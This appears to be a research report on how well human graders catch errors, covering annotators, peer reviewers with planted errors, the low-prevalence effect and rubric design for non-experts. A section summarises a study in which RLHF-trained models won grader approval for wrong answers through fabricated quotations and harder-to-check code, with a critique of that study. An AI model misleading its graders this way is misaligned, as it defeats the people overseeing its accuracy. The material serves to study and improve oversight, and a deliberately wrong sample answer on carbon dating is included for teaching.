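MedExpert's annotators may not have been looking for some of the 51 errors, since the dataset focuses on potential clinical harm. One error was about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb, and is unlikely to hurt anyone. Another was about how much bleeding is normal after the test, and could cause harm. The check shows that the published labels are incomplete under a broad definition of error. It does not give a detection rate for MedExpert's annotators, because the researchers only examined sections where GPT-5's judgments differed from the dataset's labels.

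Annotators also miss errors when they have all the information they need. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, re-examined part of DeFacto, a dataset of short summaries with their source texts. A claim counts as an error if the source does not support it, so an annotator only has to compare two texts. A language model proposed possible errors, and the researchers checked each one themselves.

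Of 500 summaries that DeFacto labelled error-free, at least 128 contained an error. Across the whole sample, the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. One summary of a championship final called the loser Australian, although the source did not give his nationality. The original annotator had noticed that the title's name was not in the source but had not mentioned the nationality.

The increase of 31% somewhat overstates the annotators' failures. DeFacto's annotators were asked for explanations that would help someone revise a summary, and an incomplete list is still useful for that. The 128 summaries are stronger evidence because the annotators had recorded no errors in them. Even so, the earlier labels contained about three-quarters of the errors in the final count, including some that the researchers had added before the model made its suggestions. That is far above the detection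 rate for the medical answers, but the texts were shorter, the source was at hand, and annotators had already found an error in most of the sampled summaries.

Adding errors that a model suggests can introduce new mistakes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a similar review of two summary datasets. When the original annotators and a language model disagreed, adjudicators mostly agreed with the model, especially if it gave detailed reasons and cited the passage. The paper warns that those reasons may have influenced the adjudicators. It also attributes many of the conflicts to different ideas of what counts as an error, so some of the "missed" errors may be disagreements about definitions.

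Using one person's labels is still common. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) presents 900 answers with one annotator's verdicts as the reference labels. It uses a second annotator's verdicts only to estimate reliability and control quality. The risk is probably smaller there than with long medical answers, because the annotator started from reference answers.

### Peer reviewers and planted errors

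Peer reviewers are experts who judge research papers before publication. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested how many planted errors reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, would find. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of medical trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, though fewer completed each review.

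The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records. The researchers chose these topics because they apply to all areas of health care and so would fall within every reviewer's field.

Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%, according to a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). Individual results varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so finding only one was not unusual.

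Every paper contained enough planted errors to deserve rejection. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. The 2008 analysis includes a particular warning to editors about errors concerning a study's context, which reviewers were likely to miss.

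The experiment also tested training. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received materials to study at home, and a third had no training. The groups received the second paper two to three months later, and the third paper about six months after that. The table gives the average number of major errors found, out of nine.

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
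| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, the trained reviewers found about one more error than the others. On the third, the differences were smaller and no longer significant after adjusting for the first paper and for multiple comparisons. About four in five of the trained reviewers who gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve.

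Training may have had a small lasting benefit. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of the medical evidence, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures match those for the *BMJ* trial's third paper when the two trained groups are combined. The difference of 0.55 has a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.90, but Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty. The trained reviewers still missed nearly two-thirds of the major errors.

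Unlike a grader who has to list every error, a reviewer can reject a paper after finding two or three serious flaws, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking at that point. The reviewers were also unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study, which may have reduced their effort or made them more careful. A few looked harder because they had found the original articles and realised that the text had been altered.

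Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of ordinary trial reports in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. Reporting deficiencies are different from false claims, but the low rate suggests that the *BMJ* result does not depend on the errors being planted.

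### Contradictions that need no medical knowledge

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people in seven countries to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published report of a stem-cell trial. A discrepancy meant two statements or results that cannot both be true. The task required little medical knowledge, though half the participants were medical students and most of the rest were doctors or scientists.

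The report had 39 errors. For example, a table gave 18.1% as the share of a group of 200 patients with a particular condition. One patient is 0.5% of 200, so the share could be 18.0% or 18.5% but not 18.1%. A measurement of oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. Some patients apparently returned for examinations after they had died or lost contact with the study.

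Readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies on average, and 62% of them found none. Even the discrepancy noticed most often was missed by 82% of readers. People who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task (only 20 minutes, among those who reported a time) did somewhat better, finding 11.5%.

Participants may have missed errors partly because they were doing a different task. When Cole and colleagues asked afterwards what they had been looking for, only 30% described searching for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Many had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about the trial's conclusions, as they would when reading any medical paper. Lack of effort may also have played a part, as the participants were volunteers whom the researchers had approached at conferences and workplaces.

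Careful analysis also missed some discrepancies. Cole and colleagues had studied the report at length and knew of 37 before the test, but the readers found two more.

These results make it hard to attribute most misses to ignorance of the subject. Confirming that 1,546 minus 1,539 is 7 requires only subtraction, but very few readers checked such figures. The next section discusses why readers accept plausible claims without checking them.

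### Difficult questions with access to the web

On other questions, lack of knowledge is clearly the main obstacle. For *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023), specialists wrote very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and other people tried to answer them. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled non-experts, who were specialists in other fields, scored 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

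The non-experts could use the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average, but this did not make up for the knowledge they lacked. However, the question writers were trying to produce questions that a search would not answer, and most claims in an ordinary report are much easier to look up.

Answering a question is also different from grading an answer. Suppose a non-expert answers each question independently and flags the machine's answer whenever the two differ. When the machine is right, the non-expert disagrees 66% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. When the machine is wrong, the non-expert misses the error only by choosing the same wrong option. If the non-expert's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, this happens 22% of the time, so the detection rate is 78%.

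Although the detection rate is 78%, the sensitivity, d′, is only about 0.4. The same calculation for the experts gives a detection rate of 88%, a false alarm rate of 35% and a d′ of about 1.6. In practice both groups would probably do worse, because language models may also tend to choose the wrong options that people find plausible.

A grader usually sees more than a chosen option. If the machine shows its reasoning, a non-expert may find an arithmetic error, a step that contradicts an earlier one, or a formula that differs from the one in a textbook. Any of these can expose a wrong solution to a question that the grader could never have answered. A convincing explanation could also mislead someone who would otherwise have remained unsure. The *GPQA* results show that searching the web is a poor substitute for expertise on the hardest questions, but they do not measure either effect, so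 they do not establish how often a non-expert would accept a wrong solution to one of those questions.

Experts are therefore likely to have the greatest advantage on claims that a search cannot settle. That advantage helps only if someone notices that the claim needs checking, which the doctors and peer reviewers often failed to do on a single reading.

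## Why plausible errors are accepted

A grader usually checks a claim only after starting to doubt it, and a plausible error raises little doubt. Good writing can make a false claim look reliable, and training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Errors are also rare in good work, and checking a claim takes more effort than accepting it. These causes often occur together, but a supervisor can partly separate them by looking at the pattern of graders' verdicts.

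### Surface cues

People who cannot judge the content of an answer still form an opinion of it. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) measured how well untrained graders tell true answers from subtly false ones. GPT-3.5 wrote a true answer, one with subtle fabrications and one with glaring fabrications to each of 54 general questions. For the colour of the sun seen from space, the answers were white, pale violet and neon green. Each of 419 people recruited online rated 18 answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw a warning beside each answer that it might be inaccurate.

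| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Glaringly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The graders ranked the answers in the right order, but on average they rated the subtly false ones as more accurate than inaccurate. The warning lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of true answers unchanged, so it made people slightly more discerning, not just more suspicious. The test may also have been easier than real grading. The answer about a violet sun began with "Surprisingly", and a false claim written as flatly as the true one would probably have been rated higher.

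In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), graders judged answers from several chatbots in three rounds of increasingly difficult tasks. As the tasks became denser, graders relied more on fluency, clear structure and plausible-looking citations instead of content, and they let well-written wrong answers pass. They also confused correctness with relevance, consistency and support from sources. However, the researchers also changed the rating forms between rounds, so task difficulty may not be the only reason for the change.

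Research on which answers people prefer suggests further cues. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises studies in which raters favoured longer answers, lists, bold text, links and agreement with their own views. Raters may prefer an answer without believing it more, since a longer answer may just be more useful. People also resist some cues better than language models do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models grading answers preferred flattering ones about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time.

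If a grader's separate scores for correctness, relevance and sourcing almost always match, the grader is probably recording one general impression. A supervisor can test for this more strictly by giving some graders a polished report and others the same claims as a plain list. If graders approve more false claims in the polished version, the presentation is influencing them.

### Training for approval

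Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve fluent, confident errors, this training can reward the language model for producing them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, a set of programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run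 it and write tests. Graders earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues used either a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments or one trained on general chatbot preferences. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because graders in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

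| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | After | All verdicts that were mistaken, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but graders approved wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often in the first setup and 18.3 points more often on APPS. In the first setup, graders' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, and 58.5% of their verdicts were then wrong, which is worse than chance.

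Laziness does not explain why graders made more mistakes after RLHF. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people do not explain it either, because 71% to 90% of graders, depending on the setup, made more mistakes.

Wrong answers written after RLHF contained fewer of the contradictions and common slips that a grader can spot without much knowledge. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more relevant. One included a fabricated quotation full of economic figures, and the grader commented that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". On APPS, one wrong program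 passed every test its grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. It was also harder to read than the earlier version.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, object that the training was unrealistic. On QuALITY, the software cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward model never saw the passage. This gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly, so it could mainly learn to make its answers sound right.

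Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general-preference setup, using full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human grading, so their result does not show how often people would approve the newer model's remaining errors. On APPS, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

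*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many developers also shorten texts during training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates the situation of people who have no time to read it.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the experiment's findings about graders less. The graders had the whole passage, yet they approved many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to persuade a judge that didn't have it. They were also competent readers and programmers, so people who do not know the subject would probably not have done better.

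A supervisor has reason to suspect this cause if a new version of a model wins more approval but is no more accurate on questions with known answers. Graders can also reveal it in their comments, by justifying their approval with the machine's own evidence, which they have not checked.

### Justifications that persuade either way

Graders often see an explanation as well as an answer. A good explanation should make a right answer easier to accept and a wrong one easier to reject. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this quality error verifiability. Their measure takes the share of correct verdicts among graders who have read the explanation, in four groups of answers, and averages them:

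v<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (v<sub>FP</sub> + v<sub>TN</sub> + v<sub>FN</sub> + v<sub>TP</sub>)

The groups depend on whether the answer is right and how a grader judged it without the explanation. FP means wrong answers the grader accepted, TN wrong answers the grader rejected, FN right answers the grader rejected, and TP right answers the grader accepted. Someone who accepts everything after reading the explanations scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 in these groups, an average of 0.5 out of a possible 1. Because each group has equal weight, someone who fails to detect errors cannot make up for it with a large number of easy correct answers.

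In one study, 19 undergraduates judged whether answers to competition-level maths problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers with an explanation and eight without, and had about three minutes for each, with no calculator or scratch paper. They judged 83.6% correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. With only about 152 verdicts of each kind, that gap is roughly four verdicts and could easily be chance. There is therefore no sign that explanations helped the students. But the students had passed a maths test, so the study is weak evidence about people who could not have worked on the problems themselves.

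For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as graders, whose verdicts agreed moderately with the students' (a kappa of about 0.5). In one comparison, which followed a model through its training on school maths problems, the score for wrong answers in the FP group fell from 0.72 to 0.60 when the model learned from preferences between answers. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower on verifiability, mainly because graders were worse at recognising their wrong answers. These models included Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, so the pattern extends to much stronger models than those in Wen's experiment, though not to the strongest current ones.

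Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent explanations hide errors. Another possibility is that an accurate model gets only hard questions wrong, and errors on those are difficult to recognise whatever the explanation. The measure only partly corrects for this, because answers that graders wrongly accepted without seeing an explanation could still range from slightly to extremely difficult.

Changing the style to numbered steps, simpler language or formal wording had mixed results, and all three changes lowered verifiability on the school maths problems. Adding uncertain wording to the answers a model was least confident in made little difference, because its confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. A grader therefore can't reliably judge an answer's accuracy by how cautious or confident it sounds.

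A supervisor can test whether explanations are misleading graders by showing some graders only the final answers and others the explanations as well. If the graders who read the explanations approve more of the wrong answers, the explanations are misleading them. A later section covers other experiments on how explanations lead people to accept AI advice.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and that the effect is hard to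 reduce.

Earlier vigilance research also found that people miss rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the examiner moves on. Grading a report is more like examining an image, since a false claim stays on the page. A grader who misses it may have read it and moved on too soon.

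One reason is a change in the criterion, the cut-off above which doubt leads to a flag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, devote a meta-analysis to these shifts. Signal detection theory shows why they can be reasonable. If a grader treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

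where p is the share of claims that are wrong. The grader from the first section had a sensitivity, d′, of 1.48. With the best criterion for each share of errors, that grader would perform as follows:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | 42% | 5% |
| 5% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1% | less than 0.01% |

The grader's ability is the same in every row. If a better model reduces the share of errors from 5% to 1%, a grader who wants to make the fewest grading mistakes should accept almost everything. Real graders do not follow the formula exactly. They also have good reason to flag more, because a missed error is often worse than a false alarm. But the calculation shows how even an attentive grader could catch a smaller share of errors in better work.

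Attention may also decline. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people missed the rarer targets mainly because their minds wandered. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another mechanism, in which people get used to answering "absent" and do so too quickly.

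Most of this evidence comes from images. The closest test with text used emails. Kaspersky, a security company, describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 33 students handled emails, with 1%, 5% or 20% of them malicious. The rarer the attacks, the more often students missed them. The sample was small, and recognising a malicious email is quite different from judging whether a medical claim is true.

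Studies of machine-written text have not yet closed this gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, but the experiment did not compare different error rates. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a suitable design. The experimenter sets the share of financial briefs that contain a wrong figure, tells the reviewer that share, and counts how many figures the reviewer looks up. But the reviewer was a language model, so the results do not directly apply to people. The low-prevalence effect probably extends to factual errors in text, but its size there is unknown.

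Supervisors can look for this effect by comparing batches with different shares of known errors. If both the detection rate and the false alarm rate fall when errors are rare, graders have become more reluctant to flag claims. If only the detection rate falls, the cause is more likely to be loss of attention or harder errors. Planting errors can counter the effect, as a later section explains. Adding graders is less dependable. In one of the image-labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining more people's labels increased the share of missed targets when only 10% of images contained a target.

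### Effort and time

Accepting a claim takes a moment, while checking it can mean finding a source, reading it and working out whether it supports the claim. A grader also usually has to explain why they flagged a claim, but not why they accepted one.

Wen's graders illustrate how little checking a time limit may allow. The QuALITY passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Graders had three minutes. They could look for particular details but could not read the whole passage, so an argument with a well-chosen quotation had an obvious advantage. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their results do not show how many more errors people would have found with more time. They note that the feedback developers use often comes from people who spend only about a minute on an answer.

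Time pressure can also lower a grader's sensitivity without changing the criterion, as in the misinformation experiment from the first section.

As models become more accurate, each remaining error takes longer to find. If checking a claim properly takes two minutes, checking 1,000 claims takes about 33 hours. That is 40 minutes per error if 50 of the claims are wrong, and 200 minutes if only 10 are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on supervising AI output, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon which finds that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. The paper adds that even motivated supervisors can check only a limited amount.

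Time records can show whether graders are cutting checks short. Warning signs include verdicts reached in seconds, unopened sources, and flags clustered in the first few pages of a long report. The supervisor can then give the same graders fewer claims to check in the same time. If they find a larger share of the errors, workload was part of the problem. Otherwise, they may lack the knowledge or sources to recognise the errors, and more time alone is unlikely to help.

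## Writing rubrics and checklists that a non-expert can apply

An expert can give non-expert graders some of the knowledge they lack by writing a rubric for one task and putting the relevant facts into its criteria. The graders then only have to compare those facts with the work. Such a rubric is close to a mark scheme that also lists likely errors. Many rubrics instead name only qualities such as accuracy and clarity, which a grader who does not know the subject cannot judge.

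### From an expert's knowledge to yes-or-no questions

1. An expert lists the facts that a correct answer must contain, then the errors it is likely to contain. A few sample answers from the same model help with the second list.
2. The expert turns each item into a question that a grader can answer by comparison. Each question covers one fact and gives the acceptable answers, along with wrong ones that look similar.
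3. The rubric states what evidence the grader must record. Usually this is the sentence that settled the question, or the word "missing".
4. Every question has a third option, "cannot tell". Graders use it for anything that appears on neither list, and an expert looks at those cases.
5. Several non-experts separately try the rubric on sample answers, some with known errors.
6. The expert rewrites the questions on which they disagreed.

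*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) had two annotators independently draft each rubric before seeing any answers, so that a persuasive answer could not influence the criteria. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts and kept only the criteria on which both annotators agreed. That last rule seems too strict for finding errors, because a fact that only one annotator remembered may be the one that matters.

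The expert does not need to know how to write a rubric. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held hour-long workshops with people who knew particular objects, such as Kerala residents who knew the state's racing boats. The workshops supplied the content of rubrics for judging machine-made images, and the researchers worked out how to apply the rubrics.

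If a rubric has no "cannot tell" option, unsure graders have to guess, and their instructions may bias the guess. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of how instructors assess students' research proposals, those who graded during the semester had to resolve uncertainty in the student's favour because grades were at stake. That is fair to students, but a grader who applies the same rule to a machine-written report accepts every doubtful claim.

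Disagreements in a trial of a rubric often come from its wording. For *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on privacy and security, researchers asked a model to explain each verdict and reworded the criteria that it interpreted differently than they did. Human graders can also explain their verdicts. *Autorubric* (2026) reports agreement (kappa) of 0.62 on factual accuracy, compared with 0.87 on how natural an answer sounded. The disagreements about accuracy were typically over whether an omission counted as an error, which a rubric can specify in advance.

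### One answer under two rubrics

Someone asks a language model how carbon-14 dating works and how old a bone is that has a quarter of its original carbon-14. The invented answer below contains errors.

> Animals take in carbon-14 with their food. When an animal dies, the intake stops and its carbon-14 gradually decays into carbon-12. Half of it is gone after about 5,730 years, so a bone with a quarter of its original carbon-14 is about 11,460 years old. The share of carbon-14 in the air has never changed, so this figure needs no correction. The method works on remains up to about 500,000 years old.

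The first rubric has one criterion: "The explanation is accurate." A non-expert can follow the explanation and confirm that twice 5,730 is 11,460, so they could easily answer yes. An expert could replace this criterion with five questions:

| Question | Accept | Reject | Verdict and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the carbon-14 start to run down? | At death; when the animal stops taking in carbon | At burial | Yes: "When an animal dies" |
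| What does carbon-14 turn into? | Nitrogen; nitrogen-14 | Carbon-12; carbon-13 | No: "carbon-12" |
| How long does half of it take to decay? | 5,690 to 5,770 years | 5,370 (swapped digits); 11,460 (time for three-quarters) | Yes: "about 5,730 years" |
| How old is the bone? | 11,300 to 11,600 years | 8,600 (assumes a steady loss); 22,900 (four half-lives) | Yes: "about 11,460 years" |
| How old can remains be for the method to work? | Up to a limit between 40,000 and 60,000 years | 500,000; millions of years | No: "up to about 500,000" |

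The same grader now finds two errors without knowing any more chemistry. The tolerances matter as much as the values. The half-life of carbon-14 is usually given as 5,730 years, plus or minus 40, and a grader given 5,730 without the tolerance might reject "about 5,700".

A trial would probably reveal a problem with the third question. Some answers use a half-life of 5,568 years, an older estimate that laboratories still use by convention to report radiocarbon ages. One grader might reject it because it is outside the range, while another might choose "cannot tell" because it is not on the list of wrong answers. The expert could then accept 5,568 if the answer calls it the conventional half-life, along with the resulting age of about 11,140 years for the bone.

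### One overall mark or separate criteria

Even experts often disagree about whole documents. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better research report in each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.43. However, choosing a preferred report leaves more room for taste than searching for errors does.

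Ofqual's *Quality of Marking* (2014) describes a study by Black and Curcin in which 12 examiners marked 50 public examination scripts both as whole scripts and question by question. When they marked whole scripts, their impression of a pupil's earlier answers affected the marks they gave to later ones (the halo effect). Marking question by question removed this effect and the most extreme errors in grades, but pupils were no more likely to receive the correct grade.

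The marks were slightly less consistent when examiners marked by question (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.752, compared with 0.795 for whole-script marking). This is weak evidence for whole-script marking, because Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly marks on different questions correlate, and a halo effect can raise it by making those marks more alike.

A supervisor can get the same protection for a machine-written report by giving different questions to different graders. A grader who answers every question may judge a doubtful sentence generously because the earlier sentences were right.

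Yes-or-no verdicts also tend to be more reliable than scales. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged how far a model had corrected its answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.45 on a five-level scale and 0.68 when the researchers reduced the levels to two. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, object that yes-or-no checklists explain nothing and miss mixed cases, such as a dataset labelled by both people and models. A checklist's author can often handle a mixed case by asking two questions, and the recorded evidence supplies some of the explanation. A scale may still be better for qualities that vary by degree, such as clarity.

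### Required facts and named errors

A criterion can require a fact or penalise an error. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses both kinds, with weights from −10 to +10. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. About 70% of the 41,180 criteria described content to include, and the rest described content to avoid.

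A rubric that only lists required facts lets some errors through. An answer could say that carbon-14 turns into nitrogen and, three paragraphs later, mention "the carbon-12 that the decay leaves behind". A grader who stops at the first statement will mark the answer correct. A penalty for naming carbon-12 anywhere catches the contradiction, but it takes longer to apply because the grader must read the whole text to be sure the error is absent. A rubric also can't list every possible error, so it makes sense to require all the essential facts and reserve penalties for the likeliest and most harmful errors.

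### General checklists and rubrics for one task

A reviewer can use a general checklist to confirm that every reference exists and that the numbers in the text match those in the tables. These checks need no subject knowledge and apply to almost any report, but they would not catch the carbon-12 error.

A rubric written for a specific task can catch subtle factual errors. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model graders were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they used a rubric that people had written for the particular question than when they used a coarser rubric or none. Most of HealthBench's criteria are written for a specific conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 35,028 such criteria and 6,152 from a set shared between conversations.

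These rubrics take a lot of time and skill to write. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The team worked with the papers' authors to write 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, which took several weeks per paper, and found it hard to train other people to write good enough rubrics. For a single report, a general checklist and a check against sources are usually more realistic.

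Some criteria will still need judgement. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-language models, assigned qualities such as naturalness to a crowd of ordinary annotators, and criteria requiring specialised knowledge to expert panels. A rubric for non-experts can make the same division by marking the questions an expert must answer.

### Weights and errors that fail the work

With equal weights, the answer about the bone scores three out of five, or 60%. That score is misleading for someone who wants to know whether carbon-14 can date a 200,000-year-old skull, because the answer is wrong on the only point they need. A weighted average has the same weakness unless the critical question outweighs almost everything else.

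Graders may not treat a criterion as decisive even when told it is essential. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. A model grader identified that one answer failed this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better. A safer approach is a mechanical rule that fails any work with a "no" on a critical question, whatever its total score.

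Recent benchmarks apply such rules differently. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which an AI system works through 100 cases in an isolated health-record system. It succeeds on a case only if it passes both the automatic checks of the records and the rubric for its reasoning and notes. *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. That rule excludes thin answers, but an answer with one dangerous mistake could still receive credit.

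Each extra critical question also raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose graders wrongly answer "no" to 2% of the questions that the work satisfies, and that these errors are independent. A perfect answer would then fail a rubric with three critical questions about 6% of the time, and one with ten about 18% of the time. A second grader should confirm any critical failure before the work is rejected.

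### Agreement between experts

HealthBench contains 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus*. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed how physicians applied 34 of the shared criteria. In most cases, two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and the verdicts differed in 22.5% of cases.

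That is more disagreement than it sounds. The physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so two people giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree in only about 35% of cases. By this rough calculation, Krippendorff's alpha is only about 0.36.

The criteria are partly responsible for the physicians' disagreement. Three language models classified about 70% of the requirements in the criteria as normative, meaning that they concern what a good answer *should* do, though the models agreed only moderately on which ones. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with more normative wording, but this explained very little of the variation.

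Missing information mattered more. When the patient's question was ambiguous or left out important context, verdicts differed in 28% of cases, compared with 13% when there was no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference (also 13%). A rubric that states what the grader should assume, such as the patient's age, may therefore prevent some disputes, but most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

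Studies that compare people with model graders report higher agreement. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), trained annotators and a model agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts agreed with the model on an average of 80.1% of ratings. These raw agreement rates may be high partly because one verdict was much more common. They also do not show whether the person or the model was right when they disagreed.

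*PaperBench* shows that precise criteria do not necessarily suit non-experts. Starace and colleagues divided each task until an expert who knew the paper could probably check a criterion in under 15 minutes. Their best-value model grader achieved an F1 score (which combines detection rate and precision) of 0.83 against expert verdicts. But splitting a task does not always reduce it to comparisons, and a criterion such as "this part of the method is implemented correctly" still requires someone who can read the code.

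### When someone else applies the rubric

The closest test of non-experts using an expert's rubric comes from Zhang and colleagues. Two people experienced in evaluating language models judged which answer was better in each of 100 pairs. The pairs came from a collection of hard cases, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The two people chose correctly 92% of the time with rubrics written by experts and 61% with rubrics written by a model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

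A bad rubric can mislead even a careful grader. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric required asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so a grader using it would favour an answer that assumed 3% and calculated correctly.

This experiment shows that rubric quality matters a great deal, but not how much using a rubric helps, because nobody graded the pairs without one. The graders may also have known some of the subjects, and choosing between two answers is easier than finding every error in one.

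*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared model graders with and without a rubric. With one, cheap and expensive models gave exam answers nearly the same scores, and the choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation. Without one, scores were higher and differed more between graders. Nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer, which suggests that a rubric writer with little time should write down the right answers before refining the wording. Human graders may respond differently, but the result fits the evidence from mark schemes.

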